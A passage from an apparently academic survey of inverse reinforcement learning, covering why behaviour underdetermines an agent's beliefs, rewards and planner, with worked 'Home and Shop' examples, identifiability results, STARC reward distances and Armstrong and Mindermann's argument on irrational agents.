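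The choices can't confirm the assumption. All three people prefer the prize to nothing, whatever the weather, so they rank the consequences the same way in every state. But their preferences can't establish whether the prize is *as good* in the rain as on a dry day. If the first person in the table is the real one, Savage's method gives a probability of rain of 2/3 when the person's actual probability is 1/2.

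The economist Edi Karni developed this criticism in a 1985 book, *Decision Making under Uncertainty*. For example, money may be worth more to a sick person who needs treatment, or less to one who can no longer enjoy what it buys. Someone who pays a high price for insurance against an illness may think the illness is likely, or may think money would matter a great deal if they fell ill, and the insurer can't tell which from the purchase alone.

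One reply is to look for a prize whose value really is constant. But Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-dependent utilities* (2016, first published in 1990) that equivalent descriptions of the same preferences can treat different acts as the constant ones. For example, suppose that tomorrow a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen, and that somebody is indifferent between getting a dollar only in the first case and getting a dollar only in the second. If a dollar is equally good in both cases, the person must think them equally likely. But the person is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. If a yen is equally good in both cases, and utility is proportional to the amount, the person must think the first case twice as likely as the second. The same choices therefore give the first case a probability of 1/2 if the dollar's value is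 assumed constant, and 2/3 if the yen's is.

Savage had noticed a related discrepancy and attributed it to using a "small world", a simplified model that leaves out much of what matters to a decision. Schervish and colleagues show that this discrepancy is another case of two equivalent descriptions treating different acts as constant.

They also prove, in a theorem similar to one of Karni's, that a unique utility can be found without any constant prize. The method needs a new, hypothetical kind of act, in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state. For instance, one could ask people to choose between a rainy day with a 50% chance of the prize and a dry day with the prize for certain. These chances come from the experiment, not from anyone's beliefs about the weather. The first person in the table values both options at 2 and is indifferent. The second values them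 at 1.25 and 5 and picks the dry day. Once a person's utilities are known, their probabilities can be worked out from their ordinary choices.

This works in theory, but nobody can make rain depend on a coin toss. The answers describe what people think they would choose, and an observer who sees only behavior doesn't have those answers.

### Assuming that the agent is right

Economists usually fix the beliefs instead of the utilities by assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct, which they call rational expectations. The analyst estimates the actual probabilities by counting how often each outcome followed each action, then treats them as the agent's beliefs. Much of IRL theory makes the same assumption without comment by taking the dynamics as known to both the observer and the agent.

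If the assumption is false, the inferred reward will be wrong. Suppose an agent has the original rewards but wrongly thinks that the road to the Shop is blocked half the time. Walking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 to it, the same as stopping, so it walks half the time. An analyst knows that the road is always open, that stopping has a reward of 1 and that leaving has a reward of 0, and correctly infers from choices at the Shop that buying has a reward of 4. To explain why the agent doesn't walk more often, the analyst has to give walking a reward of −1.

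The analyst's model now fits the behavior perfectly, but it attributes to the agent a dislike of walking that the agent doesn't have. If somebody tells the agent that the road is always open, the agent will start to walk 73% of the time. The analyst wrongly predicts no change, having thought the agent already knew this.

Researchers in machine learning have also tried to estimate beliefs and rewards together. In 2016 Herman and colleagues used demonstrations to fit a reward and a model of the dynamics jointly. The recorded transitions provided information about the dynamics that the choices did not. In 2018 Reddy and colleagues studied people who act badly because they misunderstand how something works, such as players trying to land a spacecraft on the moon in a game. They inferred the players' beliefs about the controls from tasks with known goals, and could then use those beliefs to interpret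 behavior when the goal was unknown.

### What tennis players believe about their serves

If an observer knows an agent's reward, the agent's choices are evidence about its beliefs. Professional tennis comes close to this case, since it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied whether top players aim their serves well, using a public database that records whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body.

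They first estimated the actual probability that a serve lands in, and the probability that the server then wins the point, for each direction, score and recent history of serves. From these probabilities they calculated the best serving strategy against an opponent who doesn't adapt. It would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 94%. Small improvements on each point add up over a game, so a server who wins 50% of points wins 50% of games, while one who wins 55% wins 62%.

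Anderson and colleagues next asked what the players would have to believe for their actual serves to make sense. A server who cares only about winning but still varies the direction must think the directions are about equally good, because otherwise the server would always choose the best one. The true chances of winning were not equal, so the fitted beliefs differ from the facts. They conclude that the players' mistakes come mainly from false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, not from an inability to plan.

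This makes it harder to defend the assumption that people's beliefs are correct. The usual defense is that people learn the true probabilities in situations they face often, with quick feedback and high stakes. Top tennis players meet those conditions as well as almost anyone when they serve.

But the inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. Anderson and colleagues fitted three versions of the model, in which the server plans the whole game, only the current point or only the current serve. For Andy Murray serving to Djokovic, the whole-game version requires beliefs under which Murray would win 58% of his service games. The single-point version requires beliefs under which he would win 72%, which matches his actual record. Among ten pairs of elite players, the whole-game version fitted best for only one, the single-point version for four and the single-serve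 version for three. For the other two, a purely descriptive model with no goals or beliefs fitted better than all three versions.

Even when the server's goal is known, the observer still has to assume how the server plans. The estimates are also a compromise between what the players seem to believe and what really happened, because a single set of probabilities had to fit both the choice of serves and the points that followed. The goal itself may be less certain than it looks, since a server might accept a slightly worse serve now to stay unpredictable in later games. That server would appear to have false beliefs about the current game.

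### Reading a model of the world from a capable agent

An observer who can give an agent many different goals can learn much more than one who watches tennis, where the goal is always the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent's policy across many goals determines the dynamics of its environment to within a known error. Planning derives a policy from dynamics and a goal, and IRL derives a goal from dynamics and a policy. The paper describes its method, which derives dynamics from a policy and its goals, as the missing third direction.

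The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose that an agent walking from Home reaches the Shop with probability 0.8 and is returned to Home after each attempt. The agent's goal is to predict correctly whether more than $k$ of its next 100 walks will reach the Shop. It predicts with its first move, choosing action $a$ for at most $k$ and action $b$ for more than $k$. A good agent picks $b$ when $k = 60$ and $a$ when $k = 90$. The observer varies $k$ and finds that the agent switches at around 80, which gives an estimate of 0.8 for the probability.

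The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let $\delta$ be its failure rate, so that for every goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, and let $n$ be the largest number of subgoals that it can pursue in sequence this well. If the true probability is $P$, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.8$ and $n = 101$, the bound is about 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. But for a rare event with $P = 0.001$, the bound for a perfect agent is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so an agent can perform this well without knowing that the event is possible.

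Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee put no useful limit on the error in the recovered dynamics. The average error was still low, and it fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also prove that the method cannot recover transition probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate goals. For goals that concern just the next state, they construct a policy that is optimal whatever the transition probability is, so the policy contains no information about it. The method works for longer goals because the agent has to weigh how often something will happen.

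Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that they can only partly observe. The observer then looks at which action the agent takes more than half the time. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two sides of a bet will succeed at least half as often as the best agent without knowing the probability. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

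These theorems recover the true dynamics because they assume that the agent does well in the real environment, and an agent with badly wrong beliefs would not. Richens and colleagues point out that if we instead assume the agent does well by the standards of its own model of the world, whether or not that model is right, the same procedure recovers the agent's beliefs. An agent that wrongly thinks the road is open half the time will switch sides at around 50 walks instead of 80.

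This requires much less consistency from the agent than Savage's theory does, but the agent must take on whatever goal the observer gives it. It doesn't help with an agent that has its own fixed goal and ignores requests, which is the kind of agent whose reward and beliefs are hardest to separate.

### Behavior in new situations

Even if an agent has correct beliefs and a known goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can predict about a "grounded" agent when its environment changes. A grounded agent maximizes a known utility and has accurate beliefs about what its decisions lead to in its training environment.

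The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients naturally have it at a certain level. Among those patients, the first treatment works for everyone and the second for half. The system must then treat patients who also take a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to that level.

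The second treatment could still be the better choice, because patients who reach that level naturally may differ in other ways from those who need a drug to reach it, and nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at that level. The first treatment will work for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and the second for between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that both fit everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment now works for 80% of patients and the second for 20%. In the other, the first works for 40% and the second for 80%. The system's past behavior doesn't show which model it has learned, so its next decision can't be predicted.

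By their first theorem, when a change sets some variable to a fixed value, an observer can be sure that the agent will not make a decision if and only if the worst possible result of some alternative is better than the best possible result of that decision. This condition is easier to meet when the variable often had that value before the change. Suppose 90% of patients naturally had the relevant blood pressure, and the first treatment worked for 90% of them and the second for 50%. The first treatment would then work for at least 81% of all patients and the second for at most 55%, so the system would not choose the second.

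The other theorems make different assumptions about what the observer knows. Watching an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the range of possible results. If the agent learns that something about a variable has changed, but the observer has no information about how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much earlier data there is. Knowing how common each blood pressure level is in the new population can help, but not always enough. For example, in an older population where 90% of patients have the relevant level, the system could still prefer either treatment.

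Some beliefs cannot be inferred from an agent's behavior, even in the training environment. Under one definition, a decision about a person is fair if they would have had the same result as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent's behavior is always compatible both with a belief that its decisions are fair in this sense and with a belief that they are far from fair.

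All of this assumes that the observer knows the utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that learned to pursue something else that accompanied good results in training, such as its own idea of health. They measure how much an observer can conclude by the lowest possible advantage of one treatment over the other, where −1 means the data don't help at all. With a known utility, the lowest possible advantage of the first treatment is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. If the observer knows only that the system's idea of health agrees with at least 90% of the good results, the guaranteed lower limit falls to −0.64. With no assumption about how the two are related, it is −1.

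## How much of the reward each kind of data can reveal

An observer who knows the agent's beliefs and planner still cannot recover the whole reward from behavior. Other data might help, such as Q-values, the total reward of each run, or a person's judgments of which of two runs is better. Even in unlimited amounts, each kind of data leaves a different part of the reward undetermined.

Skalse and colleagues compare these kinds of data by treating each as a function $f$ from rewards to data. If the true reward is $R^*$, the observer sees $f(R^*)$, and every reward $R$ with $f(R) = f(R^*)$ fits equally well. The function therefore sorts possible rewards into groups. With enough data, the observer can find the group that contains the true reward, but cannot tell which member it is.

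This may not matter, because people usually want a reward for some purpose, such as computing the best policy. Let $g$ be the function that turns a reward into whatever the observer needs. The ambiguity is harmless if all rewards in a group give the same result:

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Skalse and colleagues use the term "ambiguity tolerance" for how much ambiguity about the reward is acceptable for a given purpose. Most earlier researchers had added assumptions until only one reward remained. This framework instead helps an observer decide whether a unique reward is necessary.

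Anything computed from the data leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the data does. For example, a policy can be computed from a Q-function, so the policy cannot rule out any reward function consistent with that Q-function.

### Successor redistribution

Suppose the road to the Shop is blocked half the time, a blocked road ends the run, and the agent knows this. The original agent gets 0 from the walk whether or not it arrives. Another agent gets 2 for arriving and −2 for finding the road blocked. Both get an average of 0 from walking, so they have the same Q-values and behave identically, even though only the second agent's reward depends on whether the road is blocked.

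The two rewards differ by successor redistribution, which changes the rewards for the possible next states while keeping the average for each action the same:

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,R'(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

A next state with zero probability doesn't affect the agent's expected reward, so the reward for reaching it can be any number. For example, if a road is always open, the agent's reward for finding it blocked could be a million without affecting its behavior.

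Skalse and colleagues prove that the Q-function determines the reward except for successor redistribution. The table gives their results for the Q-function and other kinds of data. These results assume that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and, for noisy data, the constant $\beta$. A lottery here is a gamble over whole runs.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | What the observer learns |
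|---|---|---|
| Q-function | successor redistribution | the average reward of each action |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy policy | successor redistribution and potential shaping | how much better one action is than another in the same state |
| Optimal policy that takes every optimal action | any change that keeps the same actions optimal | which actions are best, but not by how much |
| Exact returns of whole runs | potential shaping with zero potential in starting states; any change to unreachable rewards | the total for each run, but not when the rewards arrive |
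| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | potential shaping with the same potential in all starting states; any change to unreachable rewards | the differences between totals |
| Noisy comparisons of partial runs | any change to the rewards for impossible steps | the reward for every possible step |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole runs | at least the changes for noisy comparisons, and changes of scale | the order of the totals |
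| Noiseless comparisons of partial runs | changes of scale and to impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in order and zero at zero | the order of the totals, including those of single steps |
| Choices between lotteries | the changes for noisy comparisons of whole runs, and changes of scale | the relative sizes of the differences between totals |

For noiseless comparisons of whole runs, the full set of changes is unknown.

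### What choices reveal about Home and Shop

With $\beta = 1$ and the road always open, the agent walks with probability 0.731 and buys with probability 0.982. As before, the logarithm of the odds gives the difference between the Q-values in each state:

$$\log\frac{0.731}{0.269} = 1, \qquad \log\frac{0.982}{0.018} = 4.$$

The values of Home and the Shop themselves remain unknown. Call them $h$ and $v$. Every reward that fits then has the form

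$$R_{\text{walk}} = h - 0.5v, \quad R_{\text{stop}} = h - 1, \quad R_{\text{buy}} = v, \quad R_{\text{leave}} = v - 4.$$

The original agent has $h = 2$ and $v = 4$. Changing these values amounts to potential shaping. Keeping $h = 2$ but lowering $v$ to 1 gives the agent that seems to enjoy walking and hate leaving.

If the observer doesn't know $\beta$, they can't determine the scale of the rewards either, because doubling all four rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves both probabilities unchanged. They can still conclude that the choice at the Shop matters four times as much to the agent as the choice at Home.

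For the entropy planner, one reward that fits the behavior is the logarithm of the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) starts from this reward, then adds a normalization to select one reward from all those that fit. With a weight of 1 on the entropy bonus, the logarithms are about −0.31 for walking, −1.32 for stopping, −0.02 for buying and −4.02 for leaving. Under these rewards, Home and the Shop both have a soft value of zero. The rewards reproduce the behavior perfectly, but anyone who knows the policy could calculate them without knowing where the road leads or how much the agent cares about the future.

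An optimal policy reveals less about the reward. We can build another reward that fits the policy by choosing any values for the states. Each optimal action then gets exactly the reward it needs to reach the value of its state, and every other action gets less than it would need. For example, if Home is worth 10 and the Shop is worth 2, then buying has a reward of 2, leaving can have any reward below 2, walking has a reward of 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9, and stopping can have any reward below 10.

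This assumes that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would also fit its behavior.

The observer may also see only the agent's runs, not its whole policy. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action some of the time, so its runs eventually cover every state it can reach. An optimal agent may never visit some states. If stopping had a reward of 3, an optimal agent would always stop, and the observer would never see what it does at the Shop. The reward for buying could then be 100, but only if the reward for walking were below −47, because otherwise the agent would walk.

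### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones

People who teach a system what they want often compare two runs instead of demonstrating the task. Home and Shop has three possible runs. Walking and buying has a return of 2, stopping has a return of 1, and walking and leaving has a return of 0.

Someone who never makes a mistake will always rank them in that order. The answers would be the same if the returns were 200, 1 and 0, so they reveal nothing about how large the differences are.

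A common model of human error makes mistakes rarer when the difference is larger. The probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(\beta G_1)}{\exp(\beta G_1) + \exp(\beta G_2)},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns. With $\beta = 1$, a person prefers buying to stopping 73% of the time, and buying to leaving 88% of the time. Taking the log-odds gives differences in return of 1 and 2. The mistakes show how large the differences are.

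If the person can also compare parts of runs, the observer can recover each reward separately. For example, doing nothing has a return of 0, so if the person prefers the single step of buying to doing nothing 98.2% of the time, the reward for buying must be 4.

The result depends heavily on the form of the errors. If a person chose the worse run 10% of the time, no matter how much worse it was, the mistakes would contain no information about the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues point out that the observer also needs to know the exact probability of each choice for every pair, which requires unlimited repetitions of each comparison. A person who compares each pair once provides much less information.

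Choices between lotteries reveal the relative sizes of the differences even if the agent never makes mistakes. The original agent is indifferent between stopping for certain and a coin toss between the run that ends in buying and the run that ends in leaving, because the toss is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as stopping. This indifference shows that the value of stopping is exactly halfway between the values of the other two runs, although the scale remains unknown.

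### When the ambiguity is harmless

If the environment stays the same, an observer who only wants an optimal policy can find one from most kinds of data in the table, because potential shaping, successor redistribution and changes of scale all leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Noiseless comparisons do not always reveal enough about the reward when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the road is open 60% of the time. Walking is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the original agent, so it walks. If the reward for buying were 3 instead of 4, walking would be worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and the agent should stop. Yet both rewards rank all runs and parts of runs in the same order, so an observer with perfect comparisons could not tell whether the agent should walk.

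An observer may also need to know how a reward ranks suboptimal policies, because a system that learns from the reward may never find the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. A Boltzmann-rational policy therefore reveals the whole ranking in its environment, while an optimal policy usually does not.

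The agent that enjoys walking, with rewards of 3 for walking, 1 for stopping, 1 for buying and 0 for leaving, has the same optimal policy as the original agent. But it prefers walking and leaving, which gives a return of 3, to stopping, which gives only 1, whereas the original agent prefers to stop. If a learner is trained on the wrong one of these two rewards and never discovers how to buy, it will walk and leave when it should stop, or stop when it should walk and leave.

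Combining data can also reduce the ambiguity. When the road is blocked half the time, Q-values reveal the average reward for walking but not the separate rewards for arriving and for finding the road blocked. Exact returns do not determine the potential at the Shop, but a run that ends on the blocked road gives the reward for that outcome. Q-values and returns together determine all the rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together always reveal more about the reward than either does alone, unless one already reveals everything the other does.

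### A small change in the dynamics can make the inferred reward useless

Suppose an observer studies the agent while the road is open half the time, and then somebody improves the road so that it is open 60% of the time. Let the inferred reward be $x$ for arriving and $-x$ for finding the road blocked. For any $x$ the average used to be zero, so every choice of $x$ fit the old behavior. The average is now

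$$0.6x - 0.4x = 0.2x.$$

An agent would expect a reward of 10 from the walk itself if $x = 50$, and −10 if $x = -50$. Someone who inferred $x = -50$ would predict that the agent now stops, but the original agent would walk.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen in any environment. If we pick any number for each state and action whose dynamics have changed, some reward fits the old data perfectly and has those numbers as its average rewards under the new dynamics. For each such state and action, the rewards for the possible next states have to satisfy two equations, one that fixes their average under the old probabilities and one that fixes it under the new ones. The equations always have a solution because two different sets of probabilities both add up to one, so they can't be multiples of each other.

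The theorem applies to any data that could be computed from a Q-function, including the policies of all three standard planners. It doesn't apply in the same way to exact returns, which would reveal the reward for a blocked road as soon as a run ended there. But returns give no information about the reward for a step that was impossible in the old environment.

A smaller change in the road requires more extreme rewards. If the road were open 51% of the time, $x$ would have to be 500 to make the average 10. Knowing that no reward is very large would therefore limit the error, but the theorem sets no limit on the size of rewards.

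This ambiguity also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward for walking had to be the same whether or not the agent arrived, successor redistribution could not change the reward, and the Q-function would determine it uniquely. Many researchers assume for convenience that rewards do not depend on the next state, but this may be false. For example, a traveler can care whether the road turns out to be blocked. An engineer who designs a task can avoid rewards of this kind by adding states for the different outcomes, but an observer would then need data about how the agent behaves in those states.

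Potential shaping is possible even when rewards depend only on states and actions, so a reward inferred from the policy alone can still lead to the wrong behavior when the road becomes a dead end.

### Measuring how different two rewards are

An observer may want to know how far an inferred reward is from the true one, as well as whether the two are equivalent. Subtracting one list of rewards from the other gives a misleading answer. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a very different list but the same preferences. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same outcome are almost equal, but an agent with the first would seek the outcome and an agent with the second would avoid it.

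Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that avoid both problems. The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove the effects of potential shaping and successor redistribution, by replacing each reward with a standard member of its group.
2. Divide by the overall size of the result, to remove the scale.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

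One way to carry out the first step is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$, compute its value function under the reward, and use

$$C(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s).$$

This is the advantage of each action relative to $\pi$. In Home and Shop, let $\pi$ be the policy of walking and buying.

| Reward (walk, stop, buy, leave) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
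|---|---|---|
| original: 0, 1, 4, 0 | 0, −1, 0, −4 | 0, −0.24, 0, −0.97 |
| shaped: 1.5, 1, 1, −3 | 0, −1, 0, −4 | 0, −0.24, 0, −0.97 |
| doubled: 0, 2, 8, 0 | 0, −2, 0, −8 | 0, −0.24, 0, −0.97 |
| enjoys walking: 3, 1, 1, 0 | 0, −2.5, 0, −1 | 0, −0.93, 0, −0.37 |

The original, shaped and doubled rewards are at distance 0 from each other. If we halve the ordinary distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, the rewards of the agent that enjoys walking are about 0.46 from the original rewards. Rewards that are the opposite of the original ones would be at distance 1.

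These distances limit how much harm the wrong reward can do. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy under the true reward $R_1$, and suppose that an inferred reward $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs at most

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2),$$

where $d$ is the distance and $U$ is a constant that depends on the environment. There is a matching lower bound with a smaller constant: some switch that $R_2$ approves of costs at least that much. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

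Relying on the wrong reward can cause a large loss in the worst case, even if it has the same best policy as the original reward. Suppose an agent walks 80% of the time and always buys at the Shop. Its expected return is 1.8 under the original reward and 3 under the reward in which the agent enjoys walking. A policy of always walking and then leaving also gets 3 under the second reward, but 0 under the original. Someone who trusted the second reward would see no harm in switching to this policy, but would lose 90% of the difference between the best and worst possible returns under the original reward.

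Earlier distances of this kind include EPIC (Gleave and colleagues, 2020), which removes potential shaping and scale without using the dynamics, and DARD (Wulfe and colleagues, 2022), which takes the dynamics into account. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers who know the true reward can use distances like these to test an inferred one without training a policy on it. It also says that EPIC gives an upper limit on the loss, but that limit covers only optimal policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that EPIC guarantees neither an upper nor a lower limit on the loss defined above, which covers any pair of policies and is relative to the range of possible returns. In their experiments, the new distances also tracked the worst-case loss more closely than EPIC and DARD did.

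However, the distance holds for only one environment. When Skalse and Abate apply it to IRL, all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational or entropy policy are at distance 0 from each other in the environment where the observer collected the data. If the dynamics change anywhere, some of these rewards are at distance 1 from each other, the largest possible.

They illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right takes it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so if moves to the left have the opposite rewards, both functions produce the same behavior. On a grid that isn't slippery, an agent with the first reward function goes right, while an agent with the second goes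 left.

Changing the discount factor also produces a distance of 1, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Even a tiny change can lead to a wrong prediction. If the inferred reward for Home and Shop includes a potential of −100 at the Shop, lowering the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.49 leads to the prediction that the agent will stop, when the original agent still walks.

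### Environments with infinitely many states

Most of these results assume a finite list of states and actions. A robot arm can be in infinitely many positions, and the probability that it reaches any exact position may be zero. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result for the entropy planner to such cases, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that depend on states and actions. The runs determine the reward except for potential shaping and changes on sets of states that the agent has zero probability of visiting. For example, a huge reward at one exact position would not affect behavior if the arm had zero probability of reaching it.

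They also give a test for whether a change to the reward is invisible. It is invisible if, with the change as the whole reward, every action the agent takes has zero advantage under its current policy. The change from the original rewards to the shaped ones adds 1.5 for walking and subtracts 3 for buying or leaving. With this change as the whole reward, both actions at the Shop are worth −3. Walking is worth 1.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, the same as stopping. Every action has zero advantage, so the change is invisible.

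Researchers often describe a reward as a weighted sum of a few features. Suppose the reward in Home and Shop has one weight for walking and another for doing anything at the Shop. Raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 2 doesn't change behavior. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the weight changes that don't affect behavior are the same whatever the true weights are, so an observer who knows the environment can find them before collecting any data.

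For the combinations that affect behavior, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so a hundred times as many demonstrations reduce the error itself by about a factor of ten. More demonstrations don't help estimate the combinations that don't affect behavior, which the error measure excludes.

### Acting without knowing which reward is right

When several rewards fit the data, most IRL methods pick one and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the choice is arbitrary and that these methods don't estimate how much harm a wrong choice could do. They also find the framework of Skalse and colleagues too coarse, because it counts an application as unsafe if just one of the rewards that fit gives an even slightly different result.

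They propose choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards that fit the data and $L(R, x)$ the loss from choosing $x$ if $R$ is the true reward. The robust choice achieves

$$\min_x \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} L(R,x).$$

This number is called the uninformativeness of the data for the purpose. If it is small, the observer can act safely without knowing the true reward.

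In Home and Shop, suppose the observer knows the Boltzmann-rational policy exactly and must choose for the agent after the road becomes a dead end. Rewards depend only on states and actions, so walking still has a reward of $h - 0.5v$, while stopping has a reward of $h - 1$. Walking is better by $1 - 0.5v$. If all rewards are between −4 and 4, $v$ must be between 0 and 4, so walking could be anywhere from 1 better to 1 worse than stopping.

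An observer who picked the reward with $v = 1$ would walk, and the original agent, for which $v = 4$, would lose 1 as a result. Always stopping could also lead to a loss of 1, if $v$ is 0. Tossing a coin to choose between walking and stopping limits the expected loss to 0.5, so the uninformativeness of the policy for this decision is 0.5.

The worst expected loss depends on the assumed limits on rewards. If rewards could be anywhere between −10 and 10, the worst expected loss from the coin toss would be 2, and with no limits it would be infinite. Lazzati and Metelli assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. They consider only the worst case because the observer has no probabilities for the rewards that remain possible. With such probabilities, the observer could minimize the average loss instead and might choose a different action.

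Sometimes the observer has to report a reward instead of choosing an action. The robust report is then the reward that minimizes the greatest distance to any candidate. This reward may not itself fit the data, just as the center of a ring is not part of the ring, but IRL researchers usually look only for rewards that fit.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the simpler problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another. In the dead-end example with rewards between −4 and 4, the advantage of walking over stopping lies between −1 and 1. The best estimate is the midpoint, 0, which could be wrong by 1. If the observer then learned that the agent gets a reward of 0 for leaving, $v$ would have to be 4, and stopping would certainly be better by 1. The worst-case loss would fall to zero, even though the value of Home would still be unknown.

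## Why a policy cannot be split into a planner and a reward, even with a simplicity prior

Suppose an agent stops at Home but buys whenever it is at the Shop. If it plans perfectly, it can't want the purchase very much. For example, it might get 1 for stopping, 1 for buying and 0 for anything else, so walking is worth only 0.5. But it could also have the original rewards, with 4 for buying, and look only one step ahead. Stopping then seems better than walking because it brings 1 immediately, while walking brings nothing until later.

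Anyone who wants to help this agent has to know which explanation is true. If the agent plans perfectly, it is right to stay at Home, but if it is short-sighted, persuading it to walk would raise its return from 1 to 2. The results about what each kind of data can reveal don't show which explanation is true, because they assume the observer already knows the planner.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that if the planner could be anything, every reward fits every policy. It also argues that preferring simple explanations would not remove this ambiguity. Part of that argument is a proof and part is a conjecture, and most of the later debate has been about the conjecture.

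### Any reward fits any behavior

The observer knows the dynamics and the agent's complete, deterministic policy $\pi$, but not its planner or reward. The agent's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. A pair $(p,R)$ of a planner and a reward is compatible with the agent's behavior if $p(R) = \pi$.

For every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

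A second part of the theorem starts from the planner instead. If a planner produces $\pi$ for at least one reward, then by definition some reward is compatible with it. An observer who assumes the wrong planner may therefore not notice the error, because they can still find a reward that fits, as did the observer who took the short-sighted agent for a perfect planner.

Probabilities don't avoid the problem. An observer who wants to use Bayes' rule needs the probability of the behavior under each candidate reward, which is

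$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

$P(\pi \mid R,p)$ is 1 if the planner $p$ turns $R$ into $\pi$ and 0 otherwise. The evidence for $R$ is therefore the total prior probability of the planners that turn $R$ into $\pi$, and the observer has to choose those prior probabilities before seeing anything. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is without some further assumption.

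### Five explanations of one agent

At least five planner-reward pairs fit the original agent, which walks and buys. The table's last two columns show what happens if the agent's real rewards are those in the first row and a helper takes over its decisions, optimizing the inferred reward.

| Planner | Reward for walk, stop, buy, leave | What the helper does | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational | 0, 1, 4, 0 | walks and buys | 2 |
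| anti-rational | 0, −1, −4, 0 | walks and leaves | 0 |
| greedy | 1, 0, 1, 0 | walks and buys | 2 |
| anti-greedy | −1, 0, −1, 0 | stops | 1 |
| indifferent | 0, 0, 0, 0 | anything | 0 to 2 |

The anti-rational planner looks for the lowest return instead of the highest. With every reward reversed, buying is worth −4 and walking is worth −2, compared with −1 for stopping, so the agent walks and buys because those are its worst options. A helper who believed this would try to correct the agent's mistakes by walking to the Shop and leaving, which is the worst possible outcome for the real agent.

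This trick works for any pair. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Applying it to $-R$ reverses the sign twice:

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The greedy planner takes the action with the largest immediate reward, and its reward function, $R_\pi$, gives 1 for doing whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. This pair gives a good result in the table only because the agent already acts perfectly. For the short-sighted agent, $R_\pi$ would give 1 for stopping, and the helper would repeat the agent's mistake. The anti-greedy pair again reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward, so the helper does the opposite of what the agent does.

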